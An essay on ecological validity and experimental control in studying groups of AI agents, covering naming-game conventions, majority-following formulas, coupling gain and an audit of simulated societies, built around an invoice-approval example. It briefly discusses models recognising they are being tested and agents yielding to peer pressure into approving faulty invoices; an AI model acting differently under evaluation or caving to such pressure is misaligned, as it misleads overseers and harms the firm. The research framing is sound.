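# Ecological validity and experimental control in evaluating the social behaviour of AI agents

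## What do ecological validity and experimental control mean for groups of AI agents?

A study of behaviour has ecological validity, as the term is now used, to the extent that its conditions represent the situation to which the researchers want to apply the result. It has experimental control to the extent that they hold everything fixed except the factor under study, so that they can trace a difference in outcome to that factor. Psychologists have argued since at least the 1930s about how much of one to give up for the other. Researchers who study AI agents have taken up the same argument and adopted many of the psychologists' experiments.

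A language model is a program, trained on a large body of text, that produces text in reply to text. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, memory and instructions so that it can take a series of actions, such as searching files, sending messages or approving a payment. Its social behaviour is what it does in response to other agents or people, or to affect them. A test of one agent alone can easily miss this behaviour.

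Suppose a firm wants an agent to approve suppliers' invoices. It first tests the agent alone on two hundred invoices, twenty of them faulty, and the agent stops all twenty. In the accounts department, though, the agent works in a message thread with people and other agents. When an invoice arrives with paperwork missing, a sales manager writes that the payment is late and the supplier is threatening to stop doing business with the firm. Two other agents in the thread have already approved the invoice, and the supplier's own agent sends a polite explanation for the missing paperwork. The firm's agent might or might not stop this invoice. The earlier test doesn't settle the question, because nobody in it pressed the agent to approve a faulty invoice.

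### Internal, external and construct validity

To investigate by experiment, the firm could run the thread a hundred times with two approvals already showing and a hundred times with none, keeping the invoice and the agent's instructions the same, and count how often the agent approves in each case.

Internal validity is how well a study supports its claim about cause and effect under its own conditions. If the threads with two approvals are also longer, the agent may have approved more often because the invoice was further back in the text, so the firm cannot conclude that the earlier approvals caused the increase. External validity is how far the result holds for other agents, people, tasks and settings, such as an agent built on a different model, or expense claims instead of invoices. Construct validity is whether a measure captures what it is said to measure. Suppose the firm reports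 its count as a measure of conformity. An agent might approve because it treats two earlier approvals as evidence that somebody has looked at the paperwork. That is not conformity in the usual sense, but the count would not distinguish between the two.

Agents make control easier in one respect, since a researcher can wipe an agent's memory and restart it, which is impossible with a person. But they also have more parts to hold fixed. Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, sort these parts into four layers: the underlying model; the agent built on it, with its prompt, persona and memory; the rules by which agents exchange messages; and the workflow that gives them the task. Human groups settle who speaks next by custom, but for agents someone has to write a rule, and could have written a different one. Deck and colleagues use the term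 "translation hacking" for tuning such choices until the desired result appears.

### Brunswik's two ideas

Ecological validity originally had a much narrower meaning. Egon Brunswik, a psychologist of perception, introduced the term in the 1940s for the correlation between a cue and what a perceiver infers from it. Perceivers rely on cues because they cannot directly observe most of what matters to them. *The Reality of “Real-Life” Neuroscience* (Holleman, Hooge and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an observer who guesses a stranger's age from hair colour, skin, posture and clothing. The ecological validity of grey hair is its correlation with actual age in that environment. It lies between −1 and +1, and it is a property of the environment, whether or not the observer uses the cue. Brunswik called the correlation between the cue and the guess "cue utilization", and the match between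 the guess and the true age "achievement".

This led him to criticise laboratory experiments. Experimenters of his day trained rats to find food that was always behind a black door and never behind a white one. The colour of the door predicted food perfectly, whereas most cues in a natural environment are only partly reliable.

The same thing can happen to agents. If all twenty faulty invoices in the firm's test lack an order number and all the sound ones have one, an agent can classify every invoice correctly by checking only for that number. Social cues can be distorted in the same way. If a researcher studies pressure by making every other agent in the group wrong every time, a colleague's opinion becomes a misleading cue, while in most offices colleagues are right more often than not. An agent that follows its colleagues in that experiment may be relying on a cue that would be useful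 at work. The experiment would still show that colleagues can influence the agent, but the agent's error rate would be a poor guide to its error rate in the office.

Brunswik's remedy was a separate idea, representative design, which means sampling the situations in a study from the setting of interest, as researchers sample participants from a population. In *Keep it real*, Nastase, Goldstein and Hasson (2020), who want brain research to adopt the idea, recall his charge that psychologists apply a double standard, because they choose participants so that they can generalize to other people, but pick tasks by hand and generalize to other tasks anyway. The psychologist Kenneth Hammond, once Brunswik's student, states the principle as a strict rule in *Representative Design* (1998), that researchers may generalize only to the circumstances they have sampled.

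Sampling situations from life also reduces experimental control, because naturally correlated variables stay correlated in the sample. If late payments and angry managers usually occur together, a researcher who samples real threads will struggle to tell which one influenced the agent. Nastase and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that a representative sample may contain too few instances of a rare event to support a conclusion about it. They still prefer to start from natural situations, because an experimenter who separates correlated variables may create a combination that never occurs outside the experiment.

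Later writers merged Brunswik's two ideas, and "ecological validity" came to mean roughly what he had wanted representative design to achieve. Kihlstrom (2021), in *Ecological Validity and “Ecological Validity”*, credits the psychologist Martin Orne with adapting the term to the generalization of findings beyond the laboratory. Kihlstrom accepts both uses, arguing that the cues in an experiment determine the experiment's own ecological validity. Kvavilashvili and Ellis, in *Ecological validity and the real-life/laboratory controversy in memory research*, identify two components in the modern usage, representativeness and generalizability, and conclude that it differs very little from external validity.

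Ecological validity and external validity no longer overlap if the first refers only to a study's conditions and the second only to its result. The distinction is useful because a study can have one without the other. A test environment that copies one firm's accounts department in detail might produce a result that doesn't hold at another firm, while a simple game with numbered moves might reveal a tendency that holds at both.

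### The environment as the subject meets it

By the 1970s many psychologists were calling a study ecologically valid just because it took place in a natural setting and used everyday objects. Bronfenbrenner (1977), in *Toward an Experimental Ecology of Human Development*, thought this unsound, although he also criticised how his field used laboratories. He defined ecological validity as the extent to which the environment the subjects experience has the properties the investigator supposes or assumes it has. By this definition, no setting is valid or invalid in advance. A laboratory is better than the family's home for studying how a mother and child interact in a strange place, but it can mislead an investigator who is studying ordinary family life.

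One of Bronfenbrenner's examples shows how badly laboratory behaviour can mislead. Infants at home directed more friendly behaviour (looking, smiling, reaching) toward their fathers than toward their mothers, but in the laboratory they directed more toward their mothers. Correcting for the general stiffness of laboratory behaviour would not have fixed this, because the pattern itself had changed. Bronfenbrenner therefore wanted researchers who treat laboratory behaviour as representative of behaviour elsewhere to show empirically that the two are related.

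His emphasis on the environment *as experienced* matters a good deal for agents. A prompt may describe a busy office while the model recognises a test (evaluation awareness), or the wording may reveal which behaviour the researcher expects (a demand characteristic). In both cases, the environment the agent experiences lacks a property the researcher assumed it had.

In 2001, the psychologist Mark Schmuckler made the concept easier to apply by dividing it into three dimensions: the stimuli, the task or response, and the context of the research. Schmuckler (2026) illustrates them in a later encyclopedia entry, *Ecological Validity*, with a study of childhood aggression. The school yard is the setting, the exchanges between children that lead up to a blow are the stimulus, and the blow is the response. A study may do well on one dimension and badly on another. Gunther, Anaya and Perez Edgar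 (2022) give an example in which tight control makes the stimulus less realistic, since a baby may attend differently to pictures of toys on a screen than to a toy within reach. For the invoice agent, the response is more likely to be the unrealistic part. A test can use the firm's own invoices but ask the agent to pick answer A or answer B, whereas at work the agent has to release the money or hold it.

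### Why "real world" is no standard

None of these dimensions has a fixed reference point, so researchers have to specify what the stimuli, responses and context should resemble, and "the real world" is too vague to serve as that specification. This is the central criticism in *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems* (Holleman, Hooge and colleagues, 2020), which traces the confusion to a dispute over Edward Thorndike's experiments in the 1890s. Thorndike shut hungry cats in boxes that opened when the cat worked a latch, and timed their escapes. Wesley Mills objected that cats in small enclosures cannot act naturally. Thorndike replied that Mills had called the situations unnatural without naming any concrete way in which they were unfit. Holleman and colleagues think Thorndike had the better argument, and that reviewers today still call experiments artificial without saying what a natural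 one would be.

Holleman and colleagues' modern example is a study in which two researchers recorded where people looked while baking a cake together. The researchers found that partners seldom looked at each other, then wrote that they could not generalize to the amount of partner gaze in "any given real-world interaction". Holleman and colleagues argue that there is no such category to generalize to. They would rather psychologists studied attention during cake baking, in waiting rooms and at garage sales, named each separately, and compared them to find which principles hold across settings. This might produce only a catalogue of settings with no general principle, and their paper does not show that it won't. Schmuckler is less troubled by the term, since ideas and their names evolve, but he agrees that researchers misuse it, claiming "ecological validity" for their own work as a formality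 and attacking other people's work for lacking it.

The critics are right that a testable claim has to name a target setting, the situation to which the result is meant to apply. "AI agents give way to social pressure in the real world" is too vague to test. A more specific claim might cover agents built on a given model that approve invoices in threads with two to five employees and some other agents. A reader can then check which features of that setting the study included and which it left out. This check can favour a simulation over evidence that seems more realistic. A public social network full of agents is real, but it may resemble an accounts department less than a careful simulation does.

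Naming a target setting can also lead researchers back to the laboratory. In the dispute over realism in memory research, Banaji and Crowder defended the laboratory and compared their opponent, Ulric Neisser, to a chemist who studies yeast by loitering in bakeries. Kvavilashvili and Ellis show that Neisser never asked anyone to abandon experiments. He wanted them to preserve the variables that matter in natural settings, which researchers can do only after deciding which setting they mean.

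### Human society or deployed agents

Researchers study groups of AI agents to learn about either human society or the agents themselves, and they often confuse the two aims. In studies of human society, the agents stand in for people, so a researcher can try out a policy or a survey without recruiting anyone. Other studies examine the agents as firms and public bodies will deploy them.

If the aim is to learn about human society, agents need to behave like people, and researchers have measured how closely they do. Deck and colleagues summarise two large efforts. Yeykelis and co-workers used personas run by language models to repeat 133 findings from marketing research, and reproduced 76% of the main effects. Cui and co-workers repeated 156 experiments from psychology and management, and reproduced 73% and 81% of main effects in the two fields, but only 46% to 63% of interaction effects (cases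 where one factor changes the influence of another). These results help in judging whether agents can replace survey respondents, but they are very little evidence of whether an agent will hold back a faulty invoice.

The experiment that Deck and colleagues ran themselves shows how the same number changes its meaning with the target. They started from a study that Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer published in 1992, in which 34 groups of five students chose a principle for distributing income without knowing which income class they would end up in. There were four principles on offer:

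- maximize the income of the worst-off person;
- maximize average income;
- maximize average income with a guaranteed minimum;
- maximize average income with a cap on inequality.

The students ranked the principles, practised with small real payoffs, and then tried to reach unanimous agreement through discussion. Deck and colleagues ran 33 groups of agents through an adapted version of this procedure, with student personas, limited memory, fixed speaking turns and symbolic payoffs instead of money. Each group was a complete, independent run from a fresh start, so the group is the unit of analysis.

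People and agents favoured the same principle, average income with a guaranteed minimum. Agent groups settled on it more often (29 of 33, against 23 of 34 human groups) and failed to agree less often (3 groups, against 7). Individual agents' rankings also moved closer to the group's eventual choice than people's did. Because every group held a discussion, this before-and-after change does not isolate the discussion's effect.

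The extra uniformity is a fault if a researcher wants to simulate human society, because a simulated town council built this way would deadlock less often than real councils do. But it may be a finding, and perhaps a warning, for a firm that plans to let a panel of agents divide a budget, even if the agents don't resemble students. Five agents that nearly always agree check one another less than five people would.

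This finding is tentative, however. The gap between 29 of 33 and 23 of 34 is barely large enough to count as statistically notable. A third of the agent groups also ran at temperature zero, which removes most of the randomness from a model's choice of words, and this alone may explain some of the sameness.

The differences between kinds of agent are more striking. When the personas were in English, 4 of 34 groups failed to agree; in Spanish, 15 of 34 did. Agents can therefore agree more often than people or much less often, depending on the language of their personas, which has no real counterpart in the human study. Groups built on Chinese models chose to maximize the income of the worst-off in 14 of 33 cases, compared with 4 of 33 for groups built on American models and 1 of 34 for human groups. Someone using agents to simulate human society would have to treat these differences as error.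 A buyer of agents would want to know about them before choosing a supplier, but the buyer wants the agents for budget meetings with real consequences, and Deck and colleagues say it is unclear how well behaviour in such experiments carries over to applied settings. Models also change quickly, so a result about deployed agents can go out of date when the developer replaces the model.

### Five kinds of study

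The income experiment is close to an abstract game, the kind of study in which the researcher has the most control. In other kinds, the researcher gives up some of that control to include more of a target setting. The table shows what the researcher still controls in each kind.

| Kind of study | What the researcher controls | What the researcher does not control |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract game: agents choose among a few moves with stated payoffs | Rules, payoffs, partners, number of rounds, permitted messages | The agents' choices |
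| Scripted scenario: an agent works through a written situation | The story, the documents, and what the other parties write and when | The tested agent's replies and use of tools |
| Persistent simulated world: many agents with memory act over a long period | Models, starting conditions, tools and the rules of the world | The course of events after the start |
| Public platform: agents post where outsiders can take part | The choice of data and measures, and any agents the researcher adds | Who joins, what instructions owners give their agents, how much people intervene |
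| Live work with people: agents do actual tasks alongside staff or customers | The agent's permissions and, in a trial, who works with it and when | The flow of tasks, colleagues' behaviour, outside events |

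## What can a small, tightly controlled experiment show?

The psychologist Douglas Mook wrote *In Defense of External Invalidity* (1983) to answer critics who dismissed psychology experiments because the setting was artificial or the participants were unusual. He thought these critics often wrongly assumed that experimenters were predicting that their laboratory results would also occur outside the laboratory. Many experimenters intend no such prediction.

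He described other uses for an experiment. It can test a theory's prediction about what should happen in the laboratory, and the result counts for or against the theory even if the laboratory resembles no other place. An experiment may also show that something can occur, even if it rarely does. And when researchers want to generalize, an artificial setting sometimes strengthens their case. For example, if agents reach agreement without a leader or a reward for agreeing, then agreement among agents requires neither.

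This defence works well for some claims about AI agents. For example, a developer might assure the firm with the invoices that a group of agents will show no bias as long as each agent shows none. This claim covers all groups, so a single biased group of unbiased agents refutes it, however odd the group's task. Strict control helps by ruling out other explanations for the group's bias.

Mook's defence doesn't cover claims about how often the firm's agents will approve a faulty invoice. That rate depends on how often paperwork goes missing and how often managers press for payment, and in an experiment the researcher sets both by hand. The defence also doesn't cover claims about the size of an effect in the workplace, or claims that agents are safe, since agents that behave well in one artificial setting may behave badly in another.

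*External validity is more than skin deep* (Berkowitz and Donnerstein, 1982), published a year before Mook's paper, makes much the same point as Bronfenbrenner, that whether a laboratory result carries over is an empirical question. Anyone who wants a rate therefore has to measure it directly. Mitchell (2012) lists field studies among the usual replies to doubts about external validity, along with Mook's argument that artificial experiments advance theory.

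### The naming game

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli asked whether agents can settle on a shared convention, such as a word or a greeting, when nobody chooses it for them (*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025). They used the naming game, which researchers had already studied with people and with simple mathematical agents.

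Their standard group had 24 agents, all built on the same model. At each step a program picked two agents at random, and each chose a letter from a list of ten without seeing the other's choice. If the letters matched, both agents gained 100 points, and if not, both lost 50. Each agent's prompt included both players' choices and the points from its last five encounters. The researchers shuffled the list every time so that agents could not coordinate by taking whichever letter came first.

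The prompt described a game between Player 1 and Player 2 and never mentioned a group, so an agent had a reason to match its partner but no reason to care what the 24 agents did as a whole.

Matches were rare at first, but agents responded to them very consistently. In a version with two letters, Ashery and colleagues found that an agent built on Llama 3.1 repeated its letter 99.4% of the time after a match and switched 97.3% of the time after a mismatch. A letter that produced a few early matches therefore came up more often later and eventually replaced the others. Groups built on each of the four models (three from Meta's Llama family, plus Claude 3.5 Sonnet) reached a shared letter, and all but those built on Llama 2, the least advanced model, did so within 15 rounds. With Llama 3, groups of 200 agents also converged, as did groups choosing from the whole alphabet.

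Over many runs, groups settled on some letters more often than others, even though all the letters were equally good. To find out why, Ashery and colleagues cut the list to Q and M. Agents built on Llama 3.1 showed no detectable preference when their memory was empty, choosing M 5,079 times in 10,000. Yet all 40 groups of these agents settled on M.

The bias arose from the agents' memory of earlier encounters. Choices were still balanced overall at the second encounter, but by the third, agents chose M 56.3% of the time. After playing M against Q and then Q against M, an agent chose M 84.8% of the time. An agent that treated the letters alike would choose Q just as often after the swapped history (Q against M, then M against Q), but agents chose it only 45.1% of the time. From then on, M appeared in more of the successful matches, and agents repeat choices that have succeeded.

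Each agent may have had a preference too small for the test to detect, which the group then magnified. In the mathematical version of the game, even a slight individual preference decides the outcome. But this doesn't explain the Llama 3 result, because individual agents built on that model leaned toward Q if anything (2,565 choices in 5,000), while all 40 of their groups chose M. The evidence is weaker for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose groups chose M in 26 of 40 runs. Forty tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about 8% of the time.

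Ashery and colleagues also tested how firmly a group holds to its convention. They filled every agent's memory with one letter and then introduced a committed minority of agents that always played the other letter. The table gives the smallest number of committed agents that converted the whole group.

| Model | Runs that settled on M, out of 40 | Group size in the minority test | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
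|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 40 | 48 | 6 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40 | 24 | 10 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 | 24 | 5 | 5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 36 | 24 | 16 | 11 |

The required share of committed agents ranges from 2% of the group to a 67% majority. Groups built on Llama 3.1 abandoned Q without any committed agents. In comparable experiments with people, the required share was about 25%.

Mook's distinction is useful in reading this table. One stubborn agent among 48 *can* overturn a convention, and a designer who assumed otherwise should reconsider. But the thresholds change with the model and even with the letter, and the Llama 3 figures rest on three runs per experiment. The thresholds therefore give very little indication of how many compromised agents it would take to change a practice in an accounts department.

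### Did the models already know the game?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that an observer could not tell this behaviour apart from data leakage, in which a model reproduces what was in its training text. The naming game is well known, so that text may well describe how it ends. Mook's defence of experiments that do not resemble life does not answer this objection, which is that the researchers have misdescribed what happened in the laboratory.

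In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), the naming-game team argues that the strength and direction of the bias vary between models, and that a model may recognise a game and still take the prompt literally. Their original experiments provide a stronger argument. When Ashery and colleagues replaced the letters with random six-character strings, selected so that agents had no initial preference between them, groups still favoured one string over the other. It is hard to see how a description of the naming game could have taught a model which of two random strings to favour. The finding that groups reach agreement is less secure, since a model familiar with the game might converge more readily.

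### Groups of a thousand agents

In August 2026, news reports such as Öz (2026), *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, described an experiment by a different team with a different design. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, gave their agents no memory and no points. They split a group evenly between two meaningless options. Then they repeatedly picked one agent at random, showed it a list of every other agent's current choice, and asked which option it wanted to support. They also kept randomly swapping the letters naming the options, to cancel any preference for one letter.

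For nearly all of the ten models tested, one formula described the agents' choices. Let *m* be the difference between the two camps divided by the size of the group. The probability that an agent picks the first option is then

P = ½ [1 + tanh(β*m*)],

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, and β is what De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force. Take a group of 50 split 30 to 20, so that *m* is 0.2. An agent with β = 0 tosses a coin. With β = 1 it joins the larger camp about 60% of the time, and with β = 3 about 77%.

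Physicists use the same formula for magnets, and its consequences are well understood. If β is below 1, the group never settles. It reaches full agreement quickly only if β exceeds roughly half the natural logarithm of the group's size, a threshold of about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models β also falls as the group grows, so beyond a certain size agreement becomes very unlikely. De Marzo and colleagues put this size at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, β was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group they considered.

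De Marzo and colleagues timed how long GPT-4 Turbo agents took to reach agreement in only one group of 1,000 and three groups of 500. Each group counts as one run, however many agents it contains. The case for coordination among 1,000 agents therefore rests mostly on the formula, which fits well, and on the measured values of β.

De Marzo told Öz that the results show a basic ingredient of coordination is in place, but not that agents can already work together on complex tasks. Mook would have recommended this modest reading. De Marzo also told Öz that well-behaved agents can reach "collectively misaligned states purely through conformity". The experiment makes this plausible but doesn't demonstrate it, because neither option was bad.

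In the same month, the naming-game team published a follow-up, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), which replaced the letters with eleven pairs of socially loaded words and varied the size of the group. Running a model afresh for every choice would have taken far too much computation, but an agent with two words and a memory of five encounters can be in only 1,365 memory states. The team therefore extracted the model's probability of choosing either word in each state, then simulated groups by drawing from these stored probabilities. Direct runs with the models agreed closely with the simulations. According to Shamim Quadir's announcement for City St George's, University of London, the group sizes ranged from two to a million.

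Groups sometimes amplified their members' preferences, sometimes created a preference where members had none, and sometimes reversed one. Agents built on Llama 3.1 preferred "straight" to "gay" when they had no memory, but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". For GPT-4o and the pair "White" and "African", 60% of runs ended on "African" with 3 agents, 72% with 10, 98% with 100 and effectively all with 1,000. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words.

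A larger group is more predictable in the naming game but may never agree in De Marzo and colleagues' experiment. Flint and colleagues point to a difference in design. Their agents have information only about their own recent encounters, whereas De Marzo's have information about the whole group. Someone who had read only one of these papers could easily predict the wrong effect from adding agents to a real system.

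Flint and colleagues' shortcut computes the group's behaviour from the responses of single agents, so "emergent" here means that the bias depends on histories that only arise in a group. A test of one agent with an empty memory therefore misses it. Researchers could test a lone agent on such histories, but they would need to know which ones are common. For example, if Ashery and colleagues had weighted all of Llama 3.1's early memory states equally, they would have predicted agreement on Q, but the groups chose M.

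### Measuring the pull of one neighbour

These experiments show that agents influence each other, but they don't give a simple measure of how much. *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (Yang, 2026), a single-author preprint, proposes one called the coupling gain. An agent holds an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. The researcher shows it a neighbour's opinion, records its updated opinion, and repeats the test with the neighbour's opinion changed and everything else the same. The coupling gain is the difference between the agent's two updated opinions divided by the difference between the neighbour's two opinions.

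Suppose the agent answers 50 when the neighbour says 40, and 60 when the neighbour says 80. The neighbour has moved by 40 points and the agent by 10, so the coupling gain is 10/40, or 0.25. An agent that ignores its neighbour scores 0, and one that copies it scores 1. Yang fits a line to the agent's answers across a range of neighbour opinions and uses its slope, which estimates the gain with less noise.

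Across five models the gain ran from 0.15 to 0.43, with 20 repetitions for each:

- Claude Opus 4.8: 0.15
- GPT-5.5: 0.18
- Gemini 3.5 Flash: 0.25
- Qwen3.7-max: 0.28
- DeepSeek-v4-pro: 0.43

The differences between models were much larger than the measurement error, and rewording the prompt barely changed the values.

Yang then removed the neighbour and showed the agent a bare number instead. The number affected agents about as much as the neighbour had. DeepSeek's coupling gain was 0.47 with a neighbour and 0.50 with a number, and Claude's was 0.11 and 0.09. Yang concludes that the gain measures a response to evidence in general rather than a specifically social response.

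This is a construct validity problem for any study that reports such a shift as conformity or peer influence. The agent did respond to another agent's opinion, so its behaviour was social in the broad sense used here. But the researcher can't say that it shifted because the opinion came from another agent, when a figure with no source would have had the same effect. Similarly, data from *BOUNDARY_SYNC* (2026), a study of agents that exchange assessments over ten steps, suggest that the influence comes from the text currently in the prompt, and that agents carry no lasting inner opinion from one step to the next.

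If the invoice agent defers to its colleagues' standing, the firm could respond by hiding who approved what. Hiding names will not help if the agent is swayed by any relevant number in the thread, because an old number in an attachment might then sway it as much as a manager would.

However, Yang's neighbour offered only an opinion on a scale, with no reasons attached, whereas people at work have rank, history and arguments. When Yang gave the neighbour a written argument, GPT-5.5's gain rose from 0.18 to 0.35, while DeepSeek's fell from 0.43 to 0.27. So the experiment shows that influence between agents need not be social in any deep sense, but leaves open whether it sometimes is.

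A comparison by De Marzo and colleagues seems to favour a social explanation. They asked the same models to name the most frequent letter in a sequence. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which hardly follows the majority in the group experiment, was right at least 95% of the time in the easier version, so it can identify a majority. The researchers infer that the social nature of the original prompt explains the difference. But the counting question also has a correct answer, unlike "which opinion do you want to support". A cleaner control would keep the open question and attribute the list to something other than agents, much as Yang did with the bare number.

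Yang's most useful result for anyone testing groups is that the coupling gain does not predict how groups behave. When six agents discussed a question in ordinary language, groups built on Claude and GPT-5.5, the models with the lowest gains, came close to agreement, while groups built on DeepSeek, which had the highest gain, stayed far apart. A separate measure of how far an agent moves when a whole group argues against it was a much better predictor. Across sixteen models, it correlated at −0.70 with the final spread of opinion.

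Classical theories of opinion change add up or average the pulls of an agent's neighbours, so they predict that an agent that yields to one neighbour will yield at least as much to several who agree. But DeepSeek moved noticeably for one neighbour and almost not at all for a group. Across fifteen models, susceptibility to one neighbour and to a group were negatively related, which these theories rule out, though Yang calls the evidence only suggestive (p = 0.07). Mook defended this kind of theory-testing. If a larger sample confirms the pattern, the theories are wrong about these agents, even though real meetings don't use a scale from 0 to 100.

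### More agents and more realism

Group behaviour can appear in simple settings, so a firm can look for it without building a rich, lifelike one. In the naming game, agents exchange single letters under a short set of rules, yet their groups develop preferences that the agents lack when tested with an empty memory. Testing agents in groups and testing them realistically are therefore separate improvements, and a study can make either one alone.

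A crude test with several agents and invented invoices might reveal what happens when other agents have already approved an invoice. Making the invoices in the firm's original test more lifelike would not. The firm should vary the number of agents, because Flint and colleagues found a reversal in groups of six that was absent in groups of five. If the agents begin to approve invoices that each would have stopped when working alone, the firm will know that the problem can occur, but it will need a sample of its real threads to find out how often.

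## When does the design of an experiment produce the behaviour it reports?

Suppose the firm runs its group test and finds that agents approve more faulty invoices when two colleagues have already approved them. But the agents' instructions include the line "Be a good team member and respect your colleagues' decisions." That line may explain the extra approvals, in which case the firm has measured how well its agents follow instructions.

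Psychologists have long faced the same problem with human participants. Participants may pick up on demand characteristics, which are cues to what the experimenter expects, and change their behaviour to match. In the Hawthorne effect, people change their behaviour merely because they know someone is watching. Social desirability bias leads people to give answers that make them look good, for example by overstating their generosity, and is one reason public answers differ from private ones.

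With language models, the cue is often an instruction that states the expected behaviour. Their training data also includes accounts of classic social science experiments, so a model may recognise one from its set-up and reproduce the published result. *The PIMMUR Principles* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares such models to Clever Hans, a German horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unconscious cues from its trainer.

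### An audit of simulated societies

Zhou and colleagues selected 42 papers from 2023 to 2025 that used agents to simulate human collective behaviour. They could assess only 34, because they had no access to the simulation frameworks of the other eight. They checked each paper against six principles, whose initials spell PIMMUR:

- **Profile:** agents differ in background, personality or values, and not only in name.
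- **Interaction:** agents respond to what other agents do, not to figures the researcher has written into the prompt.
- **Memory:** agents carry a changing internal state from one step to the next.
- **Minimal control:** the instructions do not prescribe the behaviour under study.
- **Unawareness:** agents cannot work out which hypothesis the experiment tests.
- **Realism:** researchers compare the outcome with data about people, not just with a theoretical model.

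Three of the 34 papers satisfied all six principles. The other 31 make up 91.2%, but the abstract gives 90.7%, which no whole number of papers out of 34 can produce. That discrepancy is too small to matter. A more important problem is that the percentage counts a paper that broke one principle the same as a paper that broke all six. According to the audit's table, four of the 31 broke only one.

To test unawareness, Zhou and colleagues showed the papers' prompts to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and asked which social phenomenon the researcher was studying. The models answered correctly in 47.6% of cases. But the question also asked whether the prompt replicated a social experiment, which was a strong hint. An agent busy with the task might never think about this without being asked. The five models also did not include those that Zhou and colleagues later used to re-run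 some of the experiments, such as GPT-3.5.

The same five models flagged 65.3% of the prompts as steering agents toward the expected result. This is probably too high, because the models often counted an assigned personality as steering when human experts did not. The hand-coded table marks 16 of the 34 papers (47%) as steering. It sensibly counts an instruction as steering if the simulation would still run without it but the reported effect might disappear.

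### Five experiments run again

Zhou and colleagues then repeated five of the experiments, first as published and then with changes meant to satisfy the principles.

| Experiment | Main change | Original design | Changed design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of fake news | Removed an instruction to show confirmation bias | 56.1% of agents believed the news | 32.8% believed it |
| Balanced relations among three agents | Agents inferred relations from conversation instead of reading them | 60.7% of outcomes balanced | 34.4% balanced |
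| Telephone game | Removed an instruction to be as accurate as possible | Messages lost their meaning slowly | Messages lost it faster |
| Herd effect | Replaced a tally of other agents' answers with a discussion | Agents often switched to the favoured answer | They switched less, in some conditions not at all |
| Growth of a friendship network | Replaced friend counts with conversations | Poor fit to the expected pattern (R² = 0.56) | Good fit (R² = 0.93) |

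In the fake news experiment, 30 agents talked in small groups over 20 rounds, after two of them had received a false story. The original prompt told agents that people often show confirmation bias and that the agents "should demonstrate a similar tendency". Deleting this instruction lowered belief by 23 points. The gap persisted when Zhou and colleagues reworded the prompts, so it doesn't depend on one phrasing. They conclude that the reported bias was an artefact of the prompt. This is a fair conclusion about the bias, but about a third of the agents still believed the news without the instruction, so the instruction doesn't explain all of the spread.

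The telephone game fits their argument less well. Their paper lists message decay among the effects that vanish or reverse under better controls, but in their re-run the decay became faster and the agents' accuracy disappeared. It is also debatable whether the instruction "as accurately as possible" is steering at all, since an employee who passes on a message is normally expected to do so accurately. In a study of office communication, removing the instruction could make the task less realistic.

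In the original herd experiment, a single agent read how many others had chosen each answer. In the re-run, it discussed the question with the other agents for five rounds and had to work out what the majority thought. It changed its answer less often, but the researchers had replaced a clear count with a conversation, and they had still told the other agents which answer to favour.

The network experiment concerns preferential attachment, the tendency of newcomers to befriend whoever already has many friends, which leaves a few members with most of the connections. De Marzo and two colleagues originally showed each new agent how many friends everyone had. Zhou and colleagues used a stricter design that hid these counts and let agents get to know one another, and the effect grew stronger.

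Together, the five re-runs support a narrower claim than "emergent behaviour vanishes". The two in which Zhou and colleagues changed only an instruction are good evidence that one sentence in a prompt can have a large effect on a group. In the other three they changed several things at once, which makes the cause harder to identify.

### Hidden relations are also harder to infer

Zhou and colleagues rely most on the experiment on balanced relations when they argue that recognition distorts results. It tests a theory by the psychologist Fritz Heider, in which three people are in balance if all are friends, or if two friends share an enemy. The version tested here also counts three mutual enemies as balanced. The experiment ran ten trials from each of the 64 possible starting patterns of liking and disliking among three agents.

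In the original design, agents read statements of who liked whom. Some then cited Heider's theory in their reasoning, which is direct evidence that they recognised the experiment. Zhou and colleagues replaced the statements with five rounds of group conversation, from which agents had to infer who liked whom. They classify this change as a way to keep agents unaware of the experiment.

But it also takes away information. An agent that wants to side with its friend against a common enemy has to know who the enemy is. If it misreads a polite conversation, it may end up in an unbalanced group while trying to do what Heider predicts. The drop from 60.7% to 34.4% could therefore come from less recognition, more mistakes about relations, or both.

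Zhou and colleagues also ran an ablation to see how much each change contributes. Letting agents describe their relations in free text made almost no difference. Adding personalities lowered the balanced share by 14 points. In the variant that hid the relations, the share was 26 points lower, which is the entire drop between the original and the final design. If the changes were cumulative, as the paper's phrase "incremental variants" suggests, hiding the relations added only about 12 points to the effect of the personalities. Those 12 points would still combine the effects of less recognition and less information.

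A better test would separate the effect of knowing the relations from the effect of being reminded of the theory. Researchers could keep the relations explicit but describe them as trading links between firms, which would give the agents the same facts with fewer reminders of the theory. Or they could keep the conversation and afterwards ask each agent who likes whom. If agents that answer correctly still form fewer balanced groups, misunderstanding the relations does not explain the result.

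### Principles for people and principles for agents

Zhou and colleagues consider the PIMMUR principles necessary when researchers claim that agent societies replicate or predict human ones, but not for every study. They accept that a simplified simulation can be valuable for studying a mechanism. Some of the principles matter less for the firm, because it is studying its own agents.

Realism, in the sense of comparison with human data, and most of what Profile requires matter only if the target is human society. If the firm will deploy five copies of one model with the same instructions, giving each copy its own personality would make the test less representative. The firm should also test its agents with whatever memory they will have at work, even if they will have none.

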